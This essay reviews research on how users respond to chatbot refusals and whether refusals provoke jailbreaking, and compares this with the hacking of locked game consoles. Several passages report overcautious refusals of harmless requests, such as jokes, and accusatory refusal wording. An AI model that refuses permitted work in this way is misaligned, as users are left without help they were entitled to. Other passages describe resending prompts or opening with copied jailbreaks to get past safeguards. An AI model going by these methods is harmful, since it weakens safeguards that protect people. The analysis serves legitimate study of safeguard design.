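Tyler thinks authorities earn legitimacy mainly through fair procedure. People want a say before a decision, and a neutral decision-maker who applies rules consistently and explains the result. They also want respect and some sign that the authority means well. According to Tyler and Mentovich, these things matter more to people than getting what they want. About 30% of people who called the police for help reported that the problem went unsolved, yet they judged the police mostly on how officers had handled the request.

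How people respond to a rule also depends on what it forbids. Hardly anyone objects to laws against murder, but people contest rules that restrict something they don't consider wrong in itself and may enjoy. Tyler and Mentovich cite smoking bans, which gained much more support once people knew that smoke harmed bystanders as well as smokers. The jailbreakers interviewed in early 2023 made a similar distinction when they were unconcerned by a private chatbot's rudeness but worried about automated hacking.

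The criminologist Lawrence Sherman combined some of these ideas in defiance theory, published in 1993 to explain why the same punishment deters some people and provokes others. He argued that punishment leads to more offending when the offender thinks it unfair, has weak ties to the punisher or the community, feels condemned as a person and refuses to be ashamed. An offender with strong ties who accepts the punishment as fair should be deterred. If these influences cancel out, the punishment makes no difference. Defiance theory therefore applies better to an account ban than to a single refusal, which takes little from the user and implies little wrongdoing.

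### Does fair treatment make people obey?

Much of Tyler's evidence comes from surveys. In the best known, interviewers telephoned 1,575 people in Chicago and spoke to 804 of them again a year later. Its results show how hard it is to measure obedience by asking people about it. When asked whether they had ever taken inexpensive items from shops without paying, all 1,575 said "never". For the second round, the researchers offered finer answers such as "almost never" to encourage people to admit to any lawbreaking.

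Researchers have since pooled 64 studies from 1990 to early 2018. People who thought the authorities treated them fairly were much more likely to consider them legitimate (a correlation of .47). Obeying the law was more weakly correlated with both legitimacy (.14) and fair treatment (.10). In the few studies that followed people over time, the correlation between legitimacy and obedience was .23, or about .19 after the researchers adjusted for studies that probably went unpublished. Fair treatment had no reliable direct effect on obedience in those studies once the researchers took legitimacy into account. In one of those studies, which followed 825 male suspects in spouse-assault cases, the correlation between fair treatment and later good behaviour was only .08.

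These figures support Tyler's claim that legitimacy and obedience go together, but they don't show that one causes the other. Law-abiding people may think well of the police because they have had little trouble with them. Nagin and Telep (2020), in *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, reviewed the research and still found no good evidence that treating people more fairly makes them obey the law more. Besides noting the shortage of randomised trials, they argue that people's opinions of the police come from a lifetime of history, family and community, so a few polite encounters are unlikely to change them. *The Limits of Procedural Justice* reaches a similar conclusion about causation and adds that tactics for winning compliance need moral scrutiny even when they work.

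In *Reforming the police through procedural justice training*, Weisburd, Telep and colleagues (2022) studied 120 high-crime streets in Tucson, Cambridge (Massachusetts) and Houston. They randomly assigned half the streets to officers who had taken a 40-hour course in fair treatment, and half to officers who hadn't. Observers who didn't know which officers had taken the course rode along on 129 shifts. They found that the trained officers gave people more of a say, showed more respect and were disrespectful much less often.

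During the trial, recorded crime on the trained officers' streets fell by 14% relative to the others. But Weisburd and colleagues found no significant difference in how residents rated the fairness or legitimacy of the police. If fair treatment reduced crime, it may not have done so by making the police seem more legitimate. Residents may also have noticed little change, because in two of the cities other officers did about half of the policing on those streets.

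Other trials have produced a similar pattern. *Procedural justice and forensic mental health* describes a review of police training that included at least one principle of fair treatment. In eight evaluations, the odds that people complied and cooperated were 1.62 times as high when the police had used the approach. In seven evaluations, the odds ratio for legitimacy was similar, at 1.58, but the estimate was too imprecise to be statistically significant, so legitimacy may still have changed.

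An AI company may find it harder than the police to earn legitimacy by treating people fairly. Tyler and Mentovich say that fair treatment works because it shows people that they belong to a group, so it should matter less when it comes from an outsider. They cite an experiment in which a rude experimenter hurt Berkeley students' self-esteem when wearing a Berkeley sweater but not when wearing a Stanford one. Few people belong to a community that OpenAI or Anthropic represents. But researchers who later pooled 123 studies of policing found no sign that fair treatment mattered less to people who identified less with the police or their community.

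### Explaining removed posts on Reddit

Online moderation is closer to chatbot safeguards than policing is. A private company or its volunteers enforce the rules, often with software, and a user who dislikes a decision can easily try again. Shagun Jhaver and colleagues studied a sample of 32 million Reddit posts and found that users who received an explanation when moderators removed a post had lower odds of having a later post removed. Explanations from bots worked about as well as those from people, which is encouraging for a company whose staff can't explain every refusal.

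Jhaver and colleagues surveyed 907 Reddit users within hours of their posts being removed. Only 18% accepted that the removal was appropriate, 37% didn't understand the reason and 29% expressed frustration. Those who had received an explanation or read the rules were more likely to think the removal was fair and to say they would post again.

Neither study was a randomised experiment. Moderators choose which removals to explain, and they may be more likely to explain them to people who seem to have made an honest mistake. Those people would probably have behaved better afterwards anyway. The explanations may also have worked by teaching people the rules rather than by making the rules seem legitimate. Knowing the rules helps a Reddit user write an acceptable post, but a chatbot user who learns exactly why a request failed can also use that knowledge to disguise the next one.

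### Predictions for chatbot safeguards

None of these experiments involved a chatbot, so what they imply for safeguards is prediction, not finding. It helps to start with the deterrence view, in which a user tries a jailbreak if

*q × B > p × F*

Here *q* is the user's estimate of the chance that the jailbreak will work, *B* is how much they want the result, *p* is their estimate of the chance of getting caught, and *F* is how much the penalty would hurt. Reactance would increase *B*, because the refusal itself makes the answer more desirable. Legitimacy would add another deterrent to the right-hand side, since people dislike breaking rules they respect. Nobody has tested this formula, but it shows why a stricter safeguard could have mixed effects. The safeguard lowers *q*, but if it also blocks harmless requests, it may raise *B* and make the rule seem less legitimate.

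Laurin's studies lead to the most distinctive prediction, which is that a safeguard widely known to be breakable should meet more resistance than one people think nobody can break. The breakable safeguard resembles the uncertain speed limit, because the rule exists but may not bind. If so, published jailbreaks do damage beyond the people who copy them, because everyone else learns from them that the rule can be beaten. Pliny's claim that every model was jailbroken on its first day would have the same effect on anyone who believed it.

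There are reasons to be cautious about this prediction. Laurin and colleagues count a rule that is "difficult to enforce" as non-absolute, but they tested only laws that might not pass. Jailbreaking also takes effort and sometimes skill, unlike hoping that a law will fail. Schumpe and Leander describe a later theory of Brehm's, in which motivation is weakest when a barrier is either trivial or impossible to overcome. On that view, resistance should peak for safeguards that look difficult but beatable, and a filter that anyone can get past by rewording a request should provoke very little.

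More attempts on breakable safeguards wouldn't prove the prediction right, either, because people try more often when they expect to succeed, even if they don't want the result any more than before. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to measure how much people want the blocked answer as well as how often they try to get it. Hobbyists may also behave in the opposite way from everyone else, because a safeguard's reputation for being unbreakable attracts someone like Pliny, who enjoys beating the people who built it.

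Reactance theory also predicts that taking away something people have will anger them more than never offering it. The Reddit users who complained that a companion chatbot had suddenly become prudish fit this prediction, since they were used to more freedom. If so, a company that expects to need a restriction would do better to launch with it than to add it later. The same reasoning applies to phones and consoles whose makers removed a feature after people had bought them.

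Offering an alternative should reduce reactance. Schumpe and Leander recommend giving people another way to reach the same goal instead of only telling them to stop. In one experiment, thrill-seekers became less willing to support political violence after learning about a peaceful but exciting way to pursue their cause. A chatbot could similarly decline to write an exploit but help fix the flaw. This would help a programmer who wants secure software, but not someone who wants to break into a system.

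Tyler's work suggests that users would respect rules against helping people harm others more than rules that protect adults from rude language or from information about their own health. A company that enforces both in the same tone might weaken users' respect for the rules that matter most. Explanations and a way to appeal should help with users who had an ordinary reason to ask, but judging by the evidence from policing, they would probably increase obedience only slightly.

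Deterrence may work better on chatbots than on the street, because a company can read every message on its own service. But *F* is small for criminals with spare accounts, and a ban could backfire, as Sherman described, if the banned user is well-meaning, thinks the decision was unfair, and has no loyalty to the company. That user might move to an open-weight model or give a working jailbreak to people who still have accounts.

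## How users respond when a chatbot refuses

Several studies have shown that refusals annoy people, by asking them to rate a chatbot's replies or choose between them. This annoyance weakens a safeguard only if it leads users to look for a way around it, and few studies have recorded what people do after a refusal.

### Five ways of replying

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, showed 480 Americans eight exchanges each with a chatbot, or 3,840 pairs of questions and replies in total. Before each exchange, participants read a motive and imagined it was theirs. One question was which documents are needed to verify someone's identity. Some participants played a notary preparing for a signing, and others played a thief planning to impersonate somebody. The question was the same for both, so the chatbot could not tell them apart.

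The researchers prepared five kinds of reply. In a flat refusal, the chatbot only declined, while in an explained refusal it also gave a reason. In a redirection, it declined but offered related information. In partial compliance, it discussed the subject in general terms and left out usable details without saying so. The fifth kind was a full answer. Participants rated each reply on several scales from 1 to 7, and the table gives the average change in rating compared with a full answer.

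| Reply | Frustration | Willingness to use the chatbot again | Ethical appropriateness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | +2.85 | −2.98 | −2.36 |
| Explained refusal | +2.31 | −2.19 | −1.45 |
| Redirection | +2.27 | −2.25 | −1.71 |
| Partial compliance | +1.11 | −1.21 | −0.62 |

Partial compliance added about 60% less frustration than a flat refusal. This may be partly because some people don't notice that the chatbot has held something back. Someone who needed the missing details would probably notice eventually, but participants saw only one reply to each question and couldn't ask for more.

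Zheng and colleagues concluded that the form of the reply matters far more than the user's intent. They base this on eta squared, the share of the variation in ratings that a given factor accounts for. For ratings of ethical appropriateness, the form of the reply accounted for about 22% of the variation (0.219) and the user's intent for 0.04% (0.0004).

People may still consider intent when they judge a refusal. The researchers deliberately chose questions that sound innocent, such as how vaccines work or what makes a balanced diet, and refusing to explain vaccines looks strange whoever is asking. Motive also seems hardly to matter when averaged over all the replies because its effects on different kinds of reply largely cancelled out. According to the coefficients in the paper's detailed results, people playing a harmful role rated a flat refusal about 1.1 points more appropriate than people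 playing an innocent one did, and a full answer about 0.3 points less appropriate.

The same coefficients contradict another of the paper's conclusions, that people with harmful motives react worse to refusals. Participants in harmful roles found flat refusals about half a point less frustrating. They were acting, however, and the researchers couldn't check how seriously they took their roles. The study measured annoyance, but not whether people tried to get around refusals. Its closest measure of behaviour was whether they said they would use the chatbot again.

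### Moral and technical refusals

Visitors to the website Chatbot Arena type a prompt, see answers from two AI models and vote for the better one. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed 49,938 of these comparisons. Pasch trained software to separate refusals on ethical grounds, such as safety or legality, from technical ones, such as lacking access to live data.

Ordinary answers won 36% of the time, technical refusals 16% and ethical refusals 8%; the rest were losses or ties. When the other model gave an ordinary answer, technical refusals won 13% of the time and ethical refusals 4%.

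Pasch found that an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by about 37 percentage points and a technical one by about 21, after accounting for which models were competing and for the length and relevance of their replies. Visitors wanted answers, so it is unsurprising that refusals did worse. The gap between the two kinds of refusal is more surprising, because neither gives people what they asked for. People may resent a moral objection more than an inability to help. But the two kinds of refusal also follow different requests, and people may have particularly wanted answers to the requests that drew ethical refusals.

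Many of the ethical refusals seem to have been unnecessary. OpenAI's moderation software, which checks text for harmful content, flagged only 30% of the prompts that led to them. The unflagged prompts included requests for lighthearted jokes and for help with cheating in a video game. Refusals won 7% of the time on unflagged prompts and 11% on flagged ones, rising to 15% for requests about illegal activity. This suggests people are more willing to accept a refusal when they can see the danger. However, the other model probably refused dangerous requests more often too, which would have made a refusal less likely to lose whatever voters thought of it.

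Longer ethical refusals did better than shorter ones, and answers that came with an ethical warning still won 27% of the time against ordinary answers. Pasch left out conversations with more than one turn, partly because later turns might contain jailbreak attempts, so the votes show which answers people preferred but not whether anyone tried to get past a refusal.

In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 599 people evaluate 18 responses each, and varied how often the chatbot refused and whether it gave a reason. Reasons made people more satisfied with occasional refusals but not with frequent ones. Participants were also more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than true ones. The chatbot refused because it lacked reliable information, not because a rule forbade an answer, so the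 experiment is only a rough guide to safeguards. But it suggests that explaining each refusal isn't enough to make up for a filter that keeps blocking people.

### Refusals that accuse the user

People may dislike ethical refusals partly because they sound like accusations. In *‘I’m sorry Dave, I’m afraid I can’t do that’*, Zappavigna (2025) analysed the language chatbots use to refuse requests they treat as unsafe. The refusals opened apologetically but then tended to make the exchange more serious by turning it into a matter of right and wrong.

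The apologies have since almost disappeared. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models and used another AI system to classify the replies. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals. By early 2026, the rate was between 0% and 4%.

Li and colleagues also looked at the reasons given in the refusals. Citing the chatbot's rules puts the responsibility on the company, while calling the request harmful or wrong puts it on the user. About 70% of the refusals gave ethical reasons, 6% cited the chatbot's own rules, 1% cited inability, and 23% gave no reason. Among Claude Opus 4.6's refusals, 92% gave ethical reasons. Refusals on ethical grounds resemble the "should not" advice that provoked reactance in the British experiments.

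Even sympathetic wording can imply that something is wrong with the user. When someone asked how to paralyse a person with a knife, Claude Sonnet 3.7 suggested that they see a mental health professional if they were having thoughts of harming others. That might help someone planning an attack, but a crime writer would see that the chatbot was treating them as a possible attacker. The models were gentler about suicide and self-harm than about other subjects. Even so, around 40% of their refusals on these subjects criticised the request, although clinical guidance recommends a non-judgmental attitude.

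All 200 requests fell into harmful categories, so the figures don't measure how often chatbots lecture people about innocent ones. Li and colleagues also studied only the models' replies and say they didn't test whether different styles made users feel ashamed or try to negotiate.

The closest evidence on how tone affects behaviour comes from a project in which chatbots contacted people who had posted toxic comments and encouraged them to reflect. According to *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026), 21% of the conversations involved trolling or hostility, including swearing, dismissing the bot and trying to jailbreak it. Among people who replied to the opening question, hostility fell from 29% of conversations in the first wave to 11% in the second, when the chatbots took a more conversational approach. But the chatbots were confronting people about past comments rather than refusing a request, and the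 published figures don't separate jailbreak attempts from other kinds of hostility. Still, the results make it plausible that a less accusatory refusal would provoke less hostility.

### Refusals in mental health conversations

In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied refusals that people encountered while using chatbots for mental health support. They surveyed 32 users and 21 mental health professionals in the United States, then interviewed six users and ten professionals. Only 13 of the surveyed users had encountered a refusal in this setting, so the study can help explain what a refusal can feel like, but not estimate how many people feel that way.

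One user felt shame when the chatbot told her she was bringing up something inappropriate. Another thought refusals sounded "corporate" and clearly different from the chatbot's usual voice, and he or she took them as a sign that the company didn't care. When a third remarked that alcohol made him more tired as he got older, the chatbot replied that it couldn't give medical advice and that he should see a doctor. He no longer felt that it was on his side, and began to worry about what would happen to the information he had shared.

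Users distinguished between hard refusals, which plainly decline, and soft ones, which steer the conversation elsewhere. The woman who had felt ashamed came to prefer hard refusals because she could tell that something she'd said had triggered the system. She thought soft refusals were gentler for newcomers, but called them "camouflage" for regular users because they made it harder to trust the chatbot that was supposed to support her.

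This complicates the case for partial compliance, which also hides the refusal. Raters who see a single vague answer may prefer it to a flat refusal, but someone who uses a chatbot every day learns to recognise the evasions. A user who can't tell when the chatbot is withholding something may start to doubt its full answers too.

Three participants responded to refusals in different ways, and none described jailbreaking the chatbot. One man was angry at first but later decided that ChatGPT had been right to tell him to seek help. He lived ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre, which made the advice easier to follow. Another accepted that the chatbot was "just a machine trying to be safe" but still felt that nobody could help. A third switched to Google's Gemini, which gave at least some guidance. Another participant said that most people using the model were trying to get help, not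 to trick it.

*Beyond Compliance* (Qin, Fan and Zhu, 2026) found a similar range of reactions among 22 creative writers. The study's chatbot was set up to refuse harmless requests, such as outlining a story, and to suggest that the writers do the work themselves. Depending on the tone and the reason given, some accepted the refusal, while others would ignore it or take the request to another AI system.

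### What people do next

Refusals seem to have been fairly rare in everyday use, at least with older models. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) puts them at about 2.5% of replies in LMSYS, a large public set of chat logs, and under 1% in another called WildChat. Users generally complained about poor answers rather than refusals.

*How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) describes logs in which a student preparing for a job interview asked ChatGPT why it was qualified for the position. ChatGPT answered that it had no personal qualifications. The student then asked how to answer the question and soon got a sample answer. Another student, told that ChatGPT couldn't see the pages of a colouring book, typed "dumbass" and left. Neither student had run into a safeguard, so the first wasn't circumventing one by rewording the question.

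In *The Garden of Forking Prompts*, Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues (2026) identified 275,635 requests for stories in WildChat, 43.5% of them sexually explicit or otherwise crude, and traced how people revised their prompts. Of the sensitive prompts that followed a refusal, 17% repeated the previous request, compared with 8% of those that didn't follow one. Resending is the simplest way to get past a refusal. It can work because chatbots choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a request once and answer it the next time.

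Deshmukh and colleagues found that 83.1% of first jailbreak prompts came at the start of a conversation, so most weren't immediate reactions to a refusal. This counts against the idea that people usually turn to jailbreaks in a burst of anger. These users seem to have expected a refusal, perhaps because earlier refusals had taught them to begin with a jailbreak or because they had copied a prompt from a forum.

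Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used the randomness in chatbots' replies as a natural experiment, searching LMSYS and WildChat for nearly identical opening prompts that the same model had sometimes refused and sometimes answered. If chance decided which users were refused, any later difference in their behaviour should be due to the refusal and not to the kind of person who asked. The analysis covered 15 models and included only prompts that moderation software rated as at least slightly risky.

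Kireyev then checked whether refusals changed how often users sent another message in the same conversation. Of the 13 combinations of model and dataset with enough data for a precise estimate, seven showed a clear drop, of 3 to 17 percentage points, and six showed no clear effect. In one of those six, GPT-3.5 Turbo users sent another message 8.2 percentage points more often after a refusal. Kireyev attributes this to persistent users retrying, but the margin of error was so wide that the true effect could have been a drop.

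On the whole, refusals made people more likely to leave the conversation than to stay and argue. But some of the people Kireyev counted as leaving may have opened a new chat and tried again, or gone to another service. When Deshmukh and colleagues matched revised story prompts to the earlier versions, 94.2% of the revisions were in a different conversation. Kireyev's measure also doesn't distinguish between people who stayed to reword the request, change the subject or complain.

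How a chatbot continues after its first refusal may also affect how the user responds. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI*, a 2026 study of emotionally and ethically sensitive conversations, describes how a conversation reaches a dead end when the chatbot repeats the same refusal word for word. The study finds that the user then either escalates or stops.

In the British survey by Grosse and Ebert, the newest and the longest-standing chatbot users had tried to get past refusals more often than those in between. If people turned to jailbreaking only as their frustration built up, the newest users should have tried least.

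### When refusals do their job

If someone asks for help with something dangerous and gives up after a refusal, the safeguard has worked, even if the company loses a customer. Some of the departures that Kireyev measured may be of this kind. Many people who ask for forbidden things are probably curious or impulsive, and a small obstacle may stop them. But Kireyev set a very low threshold for counting a prompt as risky, so many of the people who left must have had harmless requests.

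People also seem to want chatbots to refuse some requests. In a study by Yu and colleagues, more than half of the people who tried to jailbreak a chatbot wanted stronger security measures afterwards. The higher ratings that Zheng and colleagues recorded from people in harmful roles also suggest this, as do the votes for refusals of illegal requests in Chatbot Arena. People may still resent a refusal when the request is their own.

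The professionals interviewed by Tang and colleagues generally supported chatbots refusing users in a mental health crisis and referring them to human help. One psychologist argued that nobody knows how a distressed user will interpret a chatbot's answer, so deferring to a professional is safest. The professionals recognised that a refusal can feel like abandonment, especially to someone who feels hopeless, but most thought letting a chatbot manage the crisis was riskier. They wanted clearer warnings about the chatbot's limits before a conversation begins, questions to find out what the user means, and referrals that suit the user's circumstances.

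An unpleasant refusal can therefore be the right one. A gentler refusal would be a better safeguard if it stopped as many harmful requests and led fewer people to look for a jailbreak, but satisfaction ratings can't show whether it would.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have randomly assigned refusals and then counted jailbreak attempts. Ordinary chat logs can be misleading about whether refusals provoke jailbreaking, because people who want forbidden things are refused more often and also have more reason to jailbreak. Refusals and jailbreaks would therefore appear together in the logs even if refusals provoked no one.

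A company could test whether refusals provoke jailbreaking by using requests that its safeguards treat as borderline but its staff have judged safe to answer. Users who had agreed to take part would randomly receive a full answer, a flat refusal, a refusal with a neutral explanation, the same refusal with added moral criticism, or a message that the system was temporarily unavailable. The unavailability message would show how people react when they get no answer but haven't been refused one. For the next 30 days, reviewers who didn't know which reply each person had received would separately count repeated requests, honest clarifications, jailbreak attempts and departures. Jailbreak attempts on unrelated subjects would be especially informative, since wanting the original answer couldn't explain them. If refusals provoke people, these attempts should be more common after a flat refusal than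 after the unavailability message, and more common still after moral criticism.

The experiment would need many participants because jailbreaking is probably uncommon. For example, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 1.5% in the share of users who jailbreak, researchers would need about 7,700 people in each of two groups. They would also have to survey participants or, with permission, track their use of other chatbots, because a company can't see when someone takes a refused request to a competitor.

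Kireyev points out that randomised tests of refusals usually raise an ethical problem, because some users must receive answers that the safeguards would normally block. Using only requests that are safe to answer avoids this, but it means occasionally refusing someone with a legitimate need. Such an experiment could test whether overcautious refusals turn users into jailbreakers, but not how someone planning serious harm would respond to a justified refusal.

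## Whether locked phones and game consoles provoked hacking

Nobody has run that experiment on chatbots, but the history of modding offers a rough substitute. Modding means altering a purchased device or program in ways its maker did not intend. Makers of phones and game consoles have locked their products for decades. A few have given hobbyists access, or taken away a freedom owners already had. If people break restrictions sooner when they resent them, the effect should be visible in how soon they hacked those products.

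Console makers lock their machines mainly to stop people playing copied games, because they often sell the console at a loss and make their money on the games. The lock usually also stops owners from running "homebrew" (programs written by hobbyists) or installing another operating system such as Linux. Michael Steil (2005), in *17 Mistakes Microsoft Made in the Xbox Security System*, pointed out that Microsoft designed a single system for the first Xbox to block Linux, homebrew and copied games. Hobbyists and pirates therefore had to break the same lock, and whichever group broke it first made the console accessible to the other. The Entertainment Software Association, the games industry's American trade body, likewise told the US Copyright Office that people hack a console for homebrew by "the very same steps" as for pirated games.

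### The PlayStation 3

Sony released the PlayStation 3 (PS3) in November 2006 with a feature called OtherOS, which let owners install Linux. Sony also sponsored a version of Linux for it, according to Steil (2010), in *Playstation 3 Hacking*. Linux ran under a hypervisor, a layer of software that controls what an operating system can access, and couldn't use all of the hardware. Some users found a way to use the 3D graphics that Sony had blocked, and Sony closed the gap with an update. Four members of the hacking group fail0verflow later recalled in a conference talk that otherwise, hardly anyone was interested in breaking the console's security (Bushing, Sven and colleagues (2010), in *Console Hacking 2010*).

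In September 2009, Sony began selling a thinner model, the Slim, without OtherOS, saying it wanted to save money. Bushing and colleagues didn't believe this, because they later got Linux running on the Slim without major changes.

In January 2010, George Hotz, already famous for hacking the iPhone, announced that he had broken into the PlayStation 3's hypervisor. He started from OtherOS, the console's feature for running Linux, according to lecture slides from the University of Arizona. He disturbed the memory hardware just as the hypervisor was reclaiming some memory from Linux, so that Linux kept its access. Bushing and colleagues considered the attack mostly of academic interest because it required awkward equipment, often failed, and exposed code that nobody knew what to do with.

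Sony responded in April 2010 with an update that removed OtherOS from the older consoles too, citing security concerns. Owners could refuse the update, but then they lost the console's online features.

PSJailbreak, the first tool that ordinary owners could use, went on sale that August. The USB device, announced by the Australian company OzMods, let people run both copied games and homebrew. Hobbyists soon figured out how it worked and published free versions. The fail0verflow group used the flaw that PSJailbreak exploited to load Linux again, and then to study the rest of the system.

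They presented the results on 29 December 2010 at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hacker conference in Berlin. Sony's worst mistake concerned digital signatures, which the console uses to recognise approved software. To sign a file, Sony combined a permanent private key, *k*, with a number, *m*, that should be random and new each time. Two signatures, *s*₁ and *s*₂, then satisfy

*s*₁ = (*h*₁ + *rk*) / *m*  and  *s*₂ = (*h*₂ + *rk*) / *m*

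*h*₁ and *h*₂ are numbers computed from the two files, and *r* is a public number that depends only on *m*. If *m* is new for each file, every signature adds another unknown, so nobody can solve for *k*. Sony used the same *m* every time, so subtracting one equation from the other gives *m* = (*h*₁ − *h*₂) / (*s*₁ − *s*₂), and either equation then gives *k*. Anyone with the key can sign a program as if they were Sony.

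A few days later, Hotz published the console's root key. SiliconANGLE's *Cryptography fail for Sony Playstation 3* (2011) reported that in the same post he invited the three console makers to contact him if they wanted their next machine to be secure. Sony sued him that month and in April announced a settlement in which he accepted a permanent injunction. Readers commenting on the announcement, PlayStation Blog's *Settlement in George Hotz Case* (2011), disagreed about OtherOS. One wanted it back, while another "didn't cry when it was taken away". Some owners had sued Sony over the removal.

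### Did losing Linux bring in the hackers?

The fail0verflow members argued that the people who used OtherOS were the hackers, so by removing it "Sony pissed off the hackers". While Linux was available, skilled hobbyists could already run their own programs and had little reason to attack the console. The Escapist reported the group's claim that the PS3 had seemed hack-proof only because nobody was really trying to hack it.

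Steil made a broader version of this argument in the same talk by comparing how long devices had lasted before they were hacked. Hackers broke the first Xbox in four months, Sony's portable PSP in two, the Xbox 360 in 12, Nintendo's Wii in one and the iPhone in 11 days. The PS3, which already ran Linux, lasted about four years. Counting from when Sony closed the system, Steil said, it lasted only 12 months, about the same as the Xbox 360. He acknowledged that this correlation did not prove causation.

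His figure of 12 months depends on which events you count from and to. The table shows the calendar months from each of three possible starting points to each of three possible dates for the break.

| Starting point | Hotz's attack, January 2010 | PSJailbreak, August 2010 | fail0verflow talk, December 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch, November 2006 | 38 | 45 | 49 |
| Slim without Linux, September 2009 | 4 | 11 | 15 |
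| Removal from older consoles, April 2010 | Before removal | 4 | 8 |

The order of events also weakens the argument. Sony removed OtherOS from existing consoles after Hotz had used it to attack the hypervisor, so anger about that removal can't explain his attack. Steil believed that the Slim had motivated Hotz, but readers commenting on his post disagreed, and one thought Hotz did it simply because nobody had done it yet. Readers also doubted that anyone could have developed, tested and manufactured PSJailbreak in the four months after the removal. Its sellers wanted money, and even Steil accepted that piracy seemed to be a key motive. The fail0verflow members said they had no idea who had developed PSJailbreak.

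The argument works better for fail0verflow's own research. PSJailbreak already let people play copied games, so a group that wanted only that could have stopped there. Its members said they didn't care about games. They kept going because they wanted a console that would start Linux without a USB device. One reader of Steil's post, apparently writing before the talk, predicted that people trying to restore OtherOS would dismantle all of the console's security. Removing Linux may therefore have made the break more complete without making it happen sooner.

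The PS3 was also badly protected. Its hypervisor ran programs without checking whether Sony had approved them, and by the group's estimate, pirates could copy games after breaking 20% of the security. Most of these flaws existed before 2010. Hackers would probably have broken the console eventually, whatever Sony did about Linux. But it survived for more than three years, while the better-protected Xbox 360 lasted only one. The simplest explanation is that few capable people were trying to break the PS3.

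A commenter on Hacker News, a technology forum, says instead that people did try for years, but OtherOS led them to attack the hypervisor, which was hard to break, when a USB attack on Sony's own game software would have been much easier. If so, Linux protected the PS3 by drawing hackers to a harder target rather than by keeping them content.

### The Xbox One

In 2007, several people who had worked on hacking the Xbox 360, including Felix Domke and Andrew "bunnie" Huang, visited Microsoft after reporting a serious flaw to the company. In a comment under bunnie studios' *Bluehat07 @ Microsoft* (2007), Huang wrote that they had urged Microsoft to separate its protections against piracy and cheating from its block on homebrew. He argued that allowing homebrew "enhances security", because hackers would otherwise attack every new console until they could run their own programs, and some would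 be less scrupulous than his group.

Microsoft eventually did something similar. Before the Xbox One went on sale in 2013, Microsoft vice president Marc Whitten promised that every console sold in shops could also work as a development kit. In Shacknews' *Every retail Xbox One can become a dev kit*, he presented this as a way for anyone to publish games, not as a security measure. Owners had to wait until March 2016 for a preview version, according to MCV's *Early preview build of Dev Mode out now*. Microsoft's *Xbox Developer Mode activation* explains that people can run their own software in developer mode but must switch back to normal mode to play shop-bought games.

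In a 2019 talk, Tony Chen of Microsoft said the console's designers had assumed that the owner was the attacker, according to an attendee's notes in 3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019). They trusted nothing outside the main chip, because an owner could tamper with the disk, the memory and every connection between parts. A security processor checked each stage of start-up, and the secret keys for a stage became unreachable once that stage had finished. Microsoft aimed to make a hack cost more than ten games, or about $600, and didn't try to stop someone with a semiconductor laboratory.

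Chen (2019) said in the abstract of his talk, *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*, that the Xbox One and Sony's PlayStation 4 had both lasted nearly six years without anyone cracking them for piracy or cheating. He was wrong about the PlayStation 4, because people had been running copied games on consoles with older software since early 2018. Chen attributed the Xbox One's record to its engineering. Neither his abstract nor 3mdeb's notes mentions developer mode. The claim that Microsoft intended that mode as a deterrent, apparently to separate hobbyists from pirates, comes from another commenter on Hacker News, who recalled a Microsoft developer saying so in a talk about console security. The claim is plausible, given what Huang had told the company, but it is second-hand.

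Hackers eventually broke the Xbox One. In 2024, Emma Kirkpatrick and Lander Brandt released Collateral Damage, an exploit that gave users control over the part of the system that runs apps. De Meo, in *Xbox Series X New Kernel Exploit Collateral Damage Released Online*, notes that developer mode already gave people access to that part, and that one of the exploit's developers said it wasn't a jailbreak. Microsoft soon blocked the exploit with an update and removed the app it relied on from the Xbox store, according to Xbox One Research's *A few things have happened since the last news recap* (2024).

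The Xbox One was not fully hacked until March 2026, more than 12 years after launch. Markus Gaasedelen, a security researcher, interrupted the chip's power supply at two precise moments during start-up so that the chip skipped some of its checks. TechSpot reported that this gave him control of the whole system, and that Microsoft can't fix the flaw with an update because the code is permanently built into the chip. The attack works only on the original model, and TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* (2026) describes it as impractical for widespread use.

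### Motive or engineering?

Giving hobbyists what they wanted probably wasn't the only reason the Xbox One stayed secure for so long. Developer mode didn't exist for more than two years after the launch, and the console stayed secure during that time too. Microsoft's promise may have kept some hobbyists patient, but probably not all of them for that long.

Better engineering explains more of the Xbox One's record. Gaasedelen had to develop new tools to find out what was happening inside the chip (Schneier on Security, *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked*, 2026). One commenter on Hacker News said that the people who had broken the Xbox 360 badly wanted to break its successor and "were just outgunned". Others thought that hackers didn't bother because most of the games were also available on PCs. That explanation is about motive, but not about whether owners resented the lock.

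Gaasedelen hacked the Xbox One even though its developer mode had let anyone run homebrew for a decade. The abstract of his talk, Thinkst's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), describes "unhackable" as less like a property and "more like a challenge". Developer mode does nothing to discourage people who want the challenge. Steil wrote in 2010 that the PS3 might never have been hacked if Sony had kept Linux. The Xbox One is a reason to doubt that, since it was much better protected and was still hacked.

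Testing whether openness protects a console by reducing the motive to hack it would require two equally secure consoles, only one of them open to hobbyists. The PlayStation 4 is the nearest match for the Xbox One. It belonged to the same generation and had no comparable mode for hobbyists, and pirates broke its protection after about four years. That fits the theory, but Microsoft's security may also have been better.

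Microsoft could have provided another test by withdrawing the Xbox's developer mode. Some owners feared it was doing so when they found their developer accounts disabled. But TechRadar's *Xbox dev mode isn't going anywhere, despite emulation concerns* reports that the company said it had no such plan and blamed a clean-up of inactive accounts.

The argument rests on about a dozen devices, so a decision about whether to include one hack can change the pattern. The people making the argument already knew how long most of the devices had lasted. Steil's list left out a 2006 hack of the Xbox 360's disc drive, which let people play copied games but not run homebrew. When readers objected, another commenter, apparently Domke, agreed that it could have had its own row. Including it would have shortened the Xbox 360's listed survival time and weakened Steil's claim that piracy was usually a side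 effect.

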